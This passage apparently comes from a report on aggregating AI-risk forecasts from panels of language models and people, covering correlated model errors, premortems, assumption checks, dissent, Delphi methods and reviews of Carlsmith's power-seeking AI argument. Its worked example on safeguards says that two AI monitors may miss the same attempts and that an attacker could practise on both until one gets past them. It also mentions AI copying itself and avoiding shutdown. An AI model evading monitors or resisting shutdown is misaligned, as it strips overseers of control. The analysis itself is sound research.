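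The researchers applied the method to 15 openly available models from five families. On the three harder datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, and the floor could prove shared errors in 2% to 11%. These figures correct for the models' tendency to answer yes too often. Without the correction, the floor detects many more errors, because a model that answers yes to everything keeps contradicting itself.

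The method works worst on the models people would most want to use, because a model trained to be consistent rarely contradicts itself. Its floor will therefore be close to zero, even if it shares many errors with other models.

The method also needs true-or-false verdicts. Suppose two models each put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and, when asked separately, the chance of no catastrophe at 80%. These should add up to 100% but add up to only 90%, so both models have made an error. It may not be the same error, because one model may have underestimated the chance of a catastrophe and the other the chance of no catastrophe.

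Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal activity of two models to pick out false claims that both had accepted. Given a random shared error and a random true claim, the classifier rated the error more likely to be false about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On datasets not used in training, the figure fell to between 64% and 66%. A classifier trained to detect falsehood in each model, rather than shared errors, did better, reaching 90% on data like its training data. So a model's internal activity can contain information that its answers don't reveal. But the researchers had to train these classifiers on claims with known answers, which don't exist for AI catastrophes.

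### Models from different developers

The usual advice is to pair models from different developers, which share slightly fewer errors than models from the same one. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often on one leaderboard and 2 points more often on the other. Kohli found an average correlation of about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different ones. Yet the three most similar pairs were all from different companies, with Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini the highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven companies, the panel's effective number fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

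Lower correlation also helps less than one might expect. Suppose two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ. By the definition of correlation, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would have, and choosing a more different partner does nothing to reduce it.

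| Error rate of each model | Correlation ρ | Both models wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

The two correlations in the table are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found within and across families of models, using a simple classifier that reads each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models across families rather than within them reduced shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another kind of classifier, the correlation also fell, from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two of the five families contained only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. Without them, the second classifier's shared error rate was 8.4% both within and across families. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an organiser would learn more by testing particular pairs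 than by checking who made the models.

AIRO's four models come from only two developers. If their errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, the four would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent forecasters. Nobody can measure the real figure for catastrophe forecasts until the forecasts resolve, but AIRO could estimate it on short-term questions.

### When a mixed panel does help

Combining models can still improve on a single one. In 2024, Verga and colleagues found that panels of smaller models from different developers outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli attributes the apparent conflict with the later results to different baselines, because Verga and colleagues compared panels with an average judge, while Kohli compared them with the best one. An organiser without an answer key can't tell which judge is best, so the average judge is often the fairer comparison.

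The most direct evidence on forecasts comes from Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. They had five models forecast 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, then scored every possible team of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. Always answering 50% scores 0, and perfect foresight scores 100. The table shows the best team and, for each model, how much lower the best team without that model scores.

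| Model | Forecasts in the best team | Points lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained further on forecasting | 2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | less than 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that either could replace the other. This fits the algebra of averaging. Among panels whose members are equally accurate, the panel whose forecasts differ most has the most accurate average, but adding a model that differs only because it is less accurate doesn't help.

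The gains are small. A difference of 1.7 points means giving about 1.2% more probability, in relative terms, to what happened. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, used the same questions to choose the best of 101 teams and to score it, and they give no confidence intervals. They consider the ranking of the models' contributions more reliable than the exact numbers. The best open-source bot in Metaculus's spring contest, which came 11th, included Grok for the same reason, an independent sign that they may be right.

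An organiser can also give the models different information. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which models that each received different evidence revised their forecasts more and herded less than models that all received the same evidence. It also reports that discussion made mixed groups of models more accurate but didn't help groups of copies of one model. In the terms of Dietrich and List's jury model, giving models separate evidence adds to the panel's total evidence, unlike adding another copy of a model to read the same evidence.

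People may be the most useful addition to a panel of models, if they make different errors. When two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the error variance by (1 + ρ)/2. This reduces the variance by 35% when ρ is 0.3, but by only about 12% when ρ is 0.77. In Metaculus's spring contest, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the teams finished almost level because many of the bots' wins were larger. So the bots avoided at least some of the Pros' worst errors. The bots also did relatively well on numerical questions and relatively badly on multiple-choice ones, although Metaculus warns that the samples are small.

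Other evidence suggests that people and models share some blind spots. Spiro compared average errors in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the Metaculus community's errors followed much the same pattern as the models', with a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of a yes by 25 points. The models presumably learned these expectations from what people had written. The resemblance disappeared after ChatGPT's release, but both results are weak evidence because there were only five subject areas, with a handful of questions in each.

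### Wrong answers and missing considerations

All of these studies measure wrong answers to questions that somebody else has set.

| Study | Task | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | Choosing a wrong option |
| Kohli | Comparing sentences or responses | Differing from the human majority or the answer key |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | Yes-or-no questions and mathematics | Giving the wrong answer |
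| Gorbett and colleagues | Judging claims | Accepting a false claim |
| Spiro, Aitchison and colleagues, Metaculus | Forecasting | Giving a low probability to what happened |

A forecast can be wrong because the model left something out, but readers can't tell from the score whether it did. None of the studies asked several models to analyse an open question, such as how AI might cause a catastrophe, and counted the important considerations they all missed. Researchers could test this directly by deliberately leaving something out of an analysis and counting how many models notice. Kohli warns that errors may be more or less correlated in open-ended work such as reviewing code.

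The closest evidence is about how similar models' open-ended writing is. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that on creative tasks, different models' responses resemble each other much more than different people's do. Kohli cites Jiang and colleagues (2025), who found that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts, both within and across model families. Lists of AI dangers from four different models would therefore probably overlap a great deal. This overlap wouldn't prove a shared omission, since the models could all be listing the right dangers.

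The formula for two models that accept the same false claim also applies to omissions. If two models each have a 30% chance of overlooking a danger, and their omissions are independent, both overlook it 9% of the time. With the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli found for wrong answers, both would overlook it 17% of the time, and with a correlation of 0.77, 25% of the time. The true correlation for omissions could be higher or lower than either figure.

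Even at 25%, the second model is worth having, because it identifies some dangers that the first misses. But an organiser gets this benefit only by keeping every consideration from every model, since a majority vote would discard anything that only one model identified. In Kohli's first test, at least one judge was right on 949 of the 1,000 items, while the majority was right on 720. Nine judges guessing at random among three answers would include the right one 97% of the time, so the higher figure doesn't show that the panel had much more information than its vote reflected. Likewise, a long list of considerations from many models is likely to contain the important one, but it is useless unless somebody can tell which one that is.

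## Exercises in which a panel tests its own premises

A panel can also look for what it has left out. People shown an incomplete fault tree overlooked the missing causes mainly because those causes didn't come to mind, so a procedure that brings more to mind should recover some of them. Project teams, military planners and intelligence analysts use several such procedures, and a forecasting panel could use any of them. Most trials of these procedures concern plans rather than probabilities, and few checked whether the participants' new ideas were right.

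### Imagining that the forecast failed

In a premortem, a team supposes that its project has already failed and explains why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the steps. Once the team knows the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, including any that would normally be impolitic to mention. Members then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. The manager later reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

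One of Klein's examples is a project to give military air planners new algorithms. During the premortem, a man who had said nothing in a long opening meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. McDermott (2023) saw a similar silence at a class on premortems that Klein taught in 2022. Klein asked for comments on the agenda and nobody spoke, though McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events.

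A premortem works partly by letting people voice doubts they already have. Forecasters in an anonymous survey may gain less from the exercise than project teams do, because they can express doubts without contradicting a manager.

Klein also writes that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it, and credits a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, the study found only that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. It didn't assess the quality of the reasons. A later medical article, *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, goes further than Klein and presents the 30% as a gain in accuracy at identifying future outcomes.

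More reasons could still help. Suppose each of ten members has a 5% chance of mentioning a particular consideration, and a premortem raises that to 6.5%. The chance that at least one member mentions it rises from 40% to 49%. But that chance stays at 40% if the extra reasons are only variations on familiar ones, and at zero if no member knows the consideration.

Several later trials measured confidence. Collins describes one by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in which 178 students evaluated a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed, as in a premortem, reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its disadvantages or listing both its advantages and disadvantages. After the students proposed improvements, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) had 53 students evaluate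 a university's response to a security breach. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Whether a forecast rises or falls presumably also depends on what the organiser tells people to imagine. A panel that has just explained why a catastrophe happened will tend to raise its estimate of the risk, and one that has explained why the century passed safely will tend to lower it, even if neither has learned anything.

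Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found another difficulty in four studies with 2,345 participants. The participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced their confidence, but also led them to blame more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. A forecaster who blames bad luck has identified only randomness in the outcome. Participants who did premortems were also no more likely than the others to act, for example by researching the question or changing their prediction.

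Lawyers in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) estimated their chances of achieving a goal they had set for a case, and the researchers later compared these estimates with the results. The lawyers were overconfident, and asking some of them why they might not succeed didn't make their estimates more accurate. They considered how they might fail instead of assuming that they had, so this wasn't quite a premortem, but it is one of the few tests that used real outcomes.

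The best evidence that a premortem can uncover an omission comes from Gallop and Bischoff (2016), whose experiment Collins also describes. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or premortems. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so a panel of senior academics could compare the teams' lists with the problems that the project had failed to foresee. The panel didn't know which method each team had used. Premortem teams identified more of those problems than brainstorming teams did, and more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible. There were only about 20 teams, and the original project's engineers presumably never held a premortem, so the trial can't show how much one would add to an already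 careful analysis.

The exercise has to change slightly when a panel is estimating a probability, because a catastrophe wouldn't prove that an estimate of 2% was wrong. The organiser could ask members to suppose that a much better informed panel has put the risk at 20%, and to explain what that panel knew. Members can't attribute that difference to bad luck. They should also explain an estimate of 0.2%, so that the exercise doesn't push them in one direction. Nobody seems to have tested this version.

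### Listing the premises

An assumption check works back from an estimate to what has to be true for it to hold, whereas a premortem works back from a failure to its causes. The best-developed version of the assumption check is assumption-based planning, which analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, designed for the US Army. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divides it into five steps. Planners first list the assumptions in a finished plan, then pick out those that are both load-bearing, meaning that the plan's success depends heavily on them, and vulnerable, meaning that events could overturn them. For these, they choose warning signs to watch for, actions that make the assumption more likely to hold, and preparations in case it fails. According to The Lateral Lens' *Assumption-Based Planning*, an earlier version of the method treated an assumption as important if the plan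 would change significantly were the assumption false.

The same test works for a forecast. Suppose the risk is R₁ if a premise is true and R₀ if it is false, and the premise has a probability a of being true. A panel that took the premise for granted will have answered R₁, when it should have answered aR₁ + (1 − a)R₀. Its answer should therefore change by

(1 − a)(R₀ − R₁)

The adjustment to the risk estimate is the chance that a premise is false (its vulnerability) multiplied by how much the risk would change if it were (its load). If a premise is 90% likely to be true, but the risk would be 25% instead of 5% if it were false, the estimate should rise by two percentage points. If a premise is only 50% likely to be true, but its being false would raise the risk only from 5% to 6%, the estimate should rise by half a point.

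The hard part is identifying the premises to test. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, 2002) blames many unwelcome surprises on assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Dewar gives the example of a man who plans a dinner at a seafood restaurant and checks the weather and the traffic, but never considers whether his guest eats fish. One remedy is to give the list of assumptions to someone who took no part in the planning, and tell them that these are all the important ones the planners could think of. Dewar reports that newcomers find some of the most critical hidden assumptions this way, because something missing from the list seems obvious to them.

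In late 2000, Dewar and his colleagues told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans assumed uninterrupted economic growth. The planner was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar says the method typically uncovers at least one or two hidden assumptions this important, but acknowledges that it is hard to measure how many surprises it has prevented. Nobody compared the organisations that used it with similar ones that planned in the ordinary way.

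Listing a possibility also doesn't ensure that people will weigh it properly. In another of Dewar's examples, American officers meet in 1940 to imagine what could start a war. One suggests a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the others dismiss the idea without considering it.

Intelligence analysts test their premises with the key assumptions check, which the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* teaches alongside other structured techniques. They write down the assumptions that guide their reading of the evidence, including unstated ones, and question each. American agencies have encouraged such techniques since they wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. But *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce) found that no agency routinely measured whether the techniques work. The few controlled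 tests it cites had mixed results.

| Technique | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Structured hypothesis testing | 2000 | Much more accurate in one experiment, little effect in another |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | 2004 | Less confirmation bias, but only among people with no professional intelligence background |
| Writing scenarios | 2005 | Less accurate predictions in two experiments |

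Analysis of competing hypotheses means listing every explanation and looking for evidence against each. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Defenders of scenarios reply that agencies use them to describe possible futures rather than predict which will occur. That is a fair defence of the agencies, but a panel on AI risk has to produce a number, and a vivid scenario can make an outcome seem more likely than it is. None of these experiments tested the key assumptions check itself.

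Artner and colleagues also examined a small sample of intelligence publications. Those that used structured techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes than the rest. The techniques may therefore help reduce omissions, but analysts often reserve them for hard questions, which may call for a broader range anyway. Many analysts complained that the techniques take too long.

### Assigned dissent and real dissent

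A panel can also red-team its premises by assigning people to attack the assumptions behind an estimate, including unstated ones. The oldest form is devil's advocacy, which the Catholic Church introduced in 1587 when it began to have someone argue against each candidate for sainthood. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also argues for a rival position. If a panel puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2%, a devil's advocate would attack the reasons for that estimate, while a dialectical critic would also build a case for a different one, such as 20%.

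According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry in 25 groups that worked on a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

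The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an assigned critic could replace a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) contains a first-person account of two experiments on the question. In the first, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss compensation for an injured person. They all favoured a low sum. The messages they received were scripted, and in some groups one member argued for a high sum. The arguments were identical in each of these groups, but some participants believed they were the member's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

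People who thought the dissent was sincere considered both sides of the case, while those who thought the dissenter was playing a role came up with more arguments for the position they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to believe it. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then proposed solutions. Sincere dissent produced more and better solutions than any of the three, even though the last kind of advocate made the same arguments as the sincere dissenter and everyone knew the advocate believed them. The account in Spirituality & Health suggests that people argue less seriously with someone who is playing a part because they can't persuade that person to change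 position.

These results are consistent with Schwenk's. Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no critic, while Nemeth and colleagues compared a devil's advocate with a sincere critic, so an assigned critic may be better than none but worse than a sincere one. Nemeth and colleagues also counted thoughts and solutions, and the injury case had no right answer to check judgments against. Because every condition used the same scripts, the sincere dissenters brought no additional knowledge, and their advantage came entirely from the listeners' belief that they were sincere.

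On real panels, sincere dissenters may also know something the others don't. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 study by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed beforehand. But in the student election experiment, groups whose members were split between two inferior candidates hardly ever found the best one.

An organiser who wants to hear the case for a 30% risk should therefore ask a member who believes that figure. But if every member has overlooked the same danger, nobody on the panel can sincerely argue that it exists, and an assigned critic is the best the panel can do on its own.

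### Private answers before and after reasons

The study of 24 types of AI risk used the Delphi method, which lets panel members disagree without confronting each other. Members answer and revise in private, and between rounds they see an anonymous summary. Because nobody knows who said what, junior members can disagree with senior ones, and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines private answers with an open discussion. Members first research the question and answer alone, usually giving a lowest and a highest plausible value as well as a best guess. A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers, and the members discuss the reasons for them and check that they all understand the question the same way. They then answer again in private, and the organiser averages these second answers. The members don't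 have to reach a consensus, so a person who still disagrees can say so.

How much either method reveals depends on what the members exchange. In the panel of 100, five people know a consideration worth 15 points. If those five keep their answers and the other 95 see only numbers and move halfway towards the average each round, the average is still about 11 points off after ten rounds. If the five explain the consideration and half of the others accept the explanation, the average is only about 7 points off after one round. But the average would move just as far if the five were mistaken and equally persuasive, so someone has to check the explanation between rounds.

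Groups that exchanged facts before stating their preferences solved hidden profiles far more often than groups that began with preferences. In IDEA and most Delphi studies, participants see the estimates before the reasons or alongside them. A panel could easily circulate only the reasons after the first round and hold back the numbers until members had answered again.

That gap between rounds also suits a premortem or a list of premises, which members can complete alone. In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between those who did a premortem in groups and those who did one individually. A sample that small could have missed a moderate difference.

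### A low and a high estimate, with one premise of each reversed

Suppose two members of a panel estimate the chance that, before 2100, AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. In this invented example, one says 2% and the other says 30%. The organiser asks both to split their estimates into steps, each conditional on the one before.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
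|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people at nearly all work by 2100 | 90% | 90% |
| An AI system, or someone using one, then attempts something that would kill on this scale | 25% | 60% |
| All the safeguards fail | 9% | 55% |
| Catastrophe | 2.0% | 29.7% |

The organiser then asks what each forecaster assumed. The forecaster who gave 9% imagined two AI monitors from different companies, each of which misses 30% of attempts, and multiplied 0.3 by 0.3. This assumes that the monitors miss attempts for unrelated reasons. The forecaster who gave 60% imagined that companies keep racing each other until the end of the century, which assumes that no smaller disaster leads governments to step in first.

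The panel negates the low forecaster's premise by supposing that the two monitors always miss the same attempts. The safeguards then fail 30% of the time, and the risk rises to 6.8%. The panel next has to explain how this could happen. Members might point out that both monitors learned from much of the same text, or that an attacker could practise on both until something got past them. Somebody who has read Kohli's study of AI judges might suggest a correlation of 0.39 between the monitors' errors. Both monitors would then miss about 17% of attempts, as in the earlier example of two models that overlook a danger, and the risk would be 3.9%. Kohli's judges compared sentences and nobody was trying to deceive them, so the true figure could be much higher. Even with a correlation of 0.39, the low forecaster's estimate nearly doubles because of a study that a colleague had already read.

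Now suppose a smaller disaster does come first and governments respond. The panel has to ask whether the warning would come in time, whether rules in a few countries would be enough, and whether the public would demand them. A member might recall that respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey greatly overestimated public concern about technology. Say the high forecaster concludes that there is an even chance of effective rules and that they would cut the risk by two thirds, to 9.9%.

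| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Premise taken for granted | Monitors fail for unrelated reasons | No smaller disaster leads to effective rules |
| Risk if the premise is true | 2.0% | 29.7% |
| Risk if it is false | 6.8% | 9.9% |
| Weight given to its being false | 39% | 50% |
| Revised estimate | 3.9% | 19.8% |

A correlation of 0.39 has the same effect here as a 39% chance that the monitors always fail together, so the low forecaster's correlation can go in the same row as the high forecaster's probability.

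Each forecaster should also consider the premise the other uncovered. If the low forecaster never thought about governments responding to a smaller disaster, the same correction would reduce 3.9% to 2.6%. But the low forecaster may have put the chance of an attempt at only 25% because of that possibility. The correction would then count it twice, so the organiser has to ask whether the 25% already includes it.

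Both forecasters gave the same first step, that AI surpasses people, and they would probably never have argued about it. Putting their lists side by side makes the shared step easy to see. But less capable systems might also cause a catastrophe, for example by helping a small group make a biological weapon. If this possibility adds one percentage point to both estimates, the high forecaster's estimate changes little in relative terms, while the low forecaster's rises from 2.6% to 3.6%. Shared premises are a good place to look for omissions because opponents have had no reason to examine them.

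### What members can retrieve

Everything in that exercise came from what a member had read or could work out. The same limit applies to premortems, assumption checks, devil's advocates and Delphi rounds. They help people remember what they know, say what they had kept to themselves and combine facts they had never put together, but they can't supply a fact that nobody on the panel knows or can infer.

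A panel can get quite far by inference. If the engineers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant had assumed that all five emergency cooling systems had failed at once, they would probably have looked for something the systems had in common. The cables were there to be inspected, so the engineers didn't need to know the answer beforehand.

The designers of Castle Bravo were in a worse position. If they had supposed in February 1954 that the yield would be 15 megatons, somebody might well have named lithium-7 as the cause. That explanation would have been creative and plausible but, according to Bates and Chadwick, wrong, and physicists still don't know the right one seventy years later.

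The five judges who assumed that AI systems fail for unrelated reasons fall between the two. Negating that assumption could lead them to ask whether the systems would all fail in the same circumstances. The published test results contain the answer, but if none of the judges knows about them or thinks to search for them, the panel will have to find someone who does.

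## Opponents, outside critics and prizes

A panel that needs someone who knows a particular set of test results should recruit from outside its members' field. Suppose 1% of AI forecasters know the results, but 30% of the engineers who test AI systems for failures do. Adding ten forecasters gives a 10% chance of including someone who knows the results, while adding two engineers gives a 51% chance. The organiser needs to know only which kinds of knowledge the panel lacks, not the specific facts it is missing.

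Outsiders also don't know what the panel has already discussed, so many of their points will be familiar. Others will be wrong because the critics misunderstand the subject. Suppose a tenth of outside criticisms identify a real error, and the panel accepts 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Out of 100 criticisms, it would accept 8 that are sound and 18 that aren't. More than two thirds of its corrections would be mistakes, even though it judged 80% of the criticisms correctly.

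### Eight weeks with the other side

In the XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risks, experts thought AI was much more dangerous than superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

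The organisers chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had written good rationales. They also chose 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Most of these were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work and paid for the study, recommended many of them.

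The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century could be the most important in history, along with other material on AI risk, and most attended three question sessions with outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

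| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
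| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI, which they could have read about in the news. Only one cited something that looks like a missing consideration, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

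Opponents who collaborate often change their views slightly. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects and found that about 34% reported a change of belief on either side, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this study were questions whose answers by 2030 would most change people's estimates. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 ideas. They made ten-minute forecasts on 33 and studied four in depth. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more if someone demonstrated these abilities, and concerned participants would worry less if years passed without a demonstration. But for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer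 would be expected to narrow the gap between their estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The gap closes so little partly because the two sides were waiting for different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were about progress in AI alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. The economic effects of AI and most measures of its capabilities made little difference to either side, which fits the earlier calculation of how LEAP's risk estimates depend on the speed of progress.

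Both groups also thought it would be highly informative to see whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because trusted people usually change their minds for good reasons. But a whole group may change its estimates for a single shared reason.

### Missing arguments or different weights

The study suggests that the two sides mostly weighed the same considerations differently. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written about its own view. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to general outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction.

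The lists didn't match completely, though. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right. The concerned group didn't list the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough, although a few of them mentioned doubts about rapid economic growth. The table suggests this argument about timing matters a great deal. Both sides expected very capable AI this century, but their median dates for when AI would be in charge were 405 years apart.

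Being able to list an argument is also a weak test of understanding, because someone who has heard of an argument may not have worked out what it implies for their own estimate. The test was also more thorough in one direction, because the organisers gave the sceptics reading and expert sessions but assigned the concerned group nothing similar on, for example, the record of past predictions of disaster. The sceptics had already kept their estimates below 1% through months of debate in the XPT, so the organisers had selected people whom these arguments didn't persuade. Comparing the lists also couldn't reveal anything that all 22 participants had missed.

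### Reviews of a six-step argument

Reviewers can look for missing premises more easily if an author has listed the argument's premises. Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, listed his in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI. The report splits existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplies their probabilities. Carlsmith's collection of reviews includes twelve by philosophers, AI researchers and others, and Good Judgment later recruited 21 superforecasters to review the report. The table compares Carlsmith's figures with the superforecasters' medians and two of the individual reviews.

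| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI that plans strategically | 65% | 80% | 77% | 30% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 75% | 15% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 50% |
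| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 30% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 75% |
| Product of the steps | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.4% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.4% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps and far more optimistic about the rest. (The product of the medians for each step needn't equal the median of the overall estimates, which may explain the gap between 0.2% and 1%.) The twelve individual estimates ranged from 0.00002%, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Both had read the same report, but their estimates differed by a factor of almost four million.

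Several reviewers thought the six steps neglected some considerations. Levinstein pointed out that people might hand power to AI systems voluntarily, which would raise the estimate, and that well-behaved systems might keep the others in check, which would lower it. An anonymous computer scientist noted that the same disaster might involve both deliberate misuse of AI and loss of control.

Neel Nanda wanted a separate step for warning shots, meaning smaller disasters that alert people to the danger. Other reviewers had also considered warning shots but disagreed about them. One expected them to prevent the worst failures, Kokotajlo saw many ways they might not come, and Soares expected a poor response even if they did. Adding the step would have made this disagreement easier to see but wouldn't have resolved it.

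Soares's deeper objection was to the direction of the argument. Carlsmith's list makes catastrophe look unlikely because six things have to happen, but one could just as well list what has to go right for humanity to survive. If survival requires each of 20 developers to keep its systems under control, and each has an independent 98% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 67%. The sceptics left this argument out of their summary two years later.

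Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also bias an estimate downwards, because people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%. If the right figure for each of six steps is 90% and a cautious forecaster says 80%, the product falls from 53% to 26%. Ben Garfinkel was surprised that his steps implied only 0.4%, as he would have guessed a couple of per cent. Kokotajlo, who worried about this effect, gave an overall estimate well above the product of his steps. The bias comes from the format of the question, so it would affect most of a panel at once. But a forecaster who overrides the product has to rely on intuition, and a long chain of necessary steps really is less likely than any one of them.

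The reviews had no obvious effect on Carlsmith's estimate. *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of the report, says he raised it from about 5% to more than 10% a year later, while the median of the twelve reviews is about 3%. Carlsmith moved somewhat towards the superforecasters after reading their reviews, but wrote that their arguments hadn't persuaded him much and that he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on such distant questions.

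### Paying for a change of mind

Carlsmith's reviewers were invited, but a prize can reach people whom no organiser has heard of. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its views on AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) listed the fund's probabilities and the changes to them that would win a prize. AGI here means, roughly, AI that could do any human job at low cost.

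| Claim | Fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control ruins humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |

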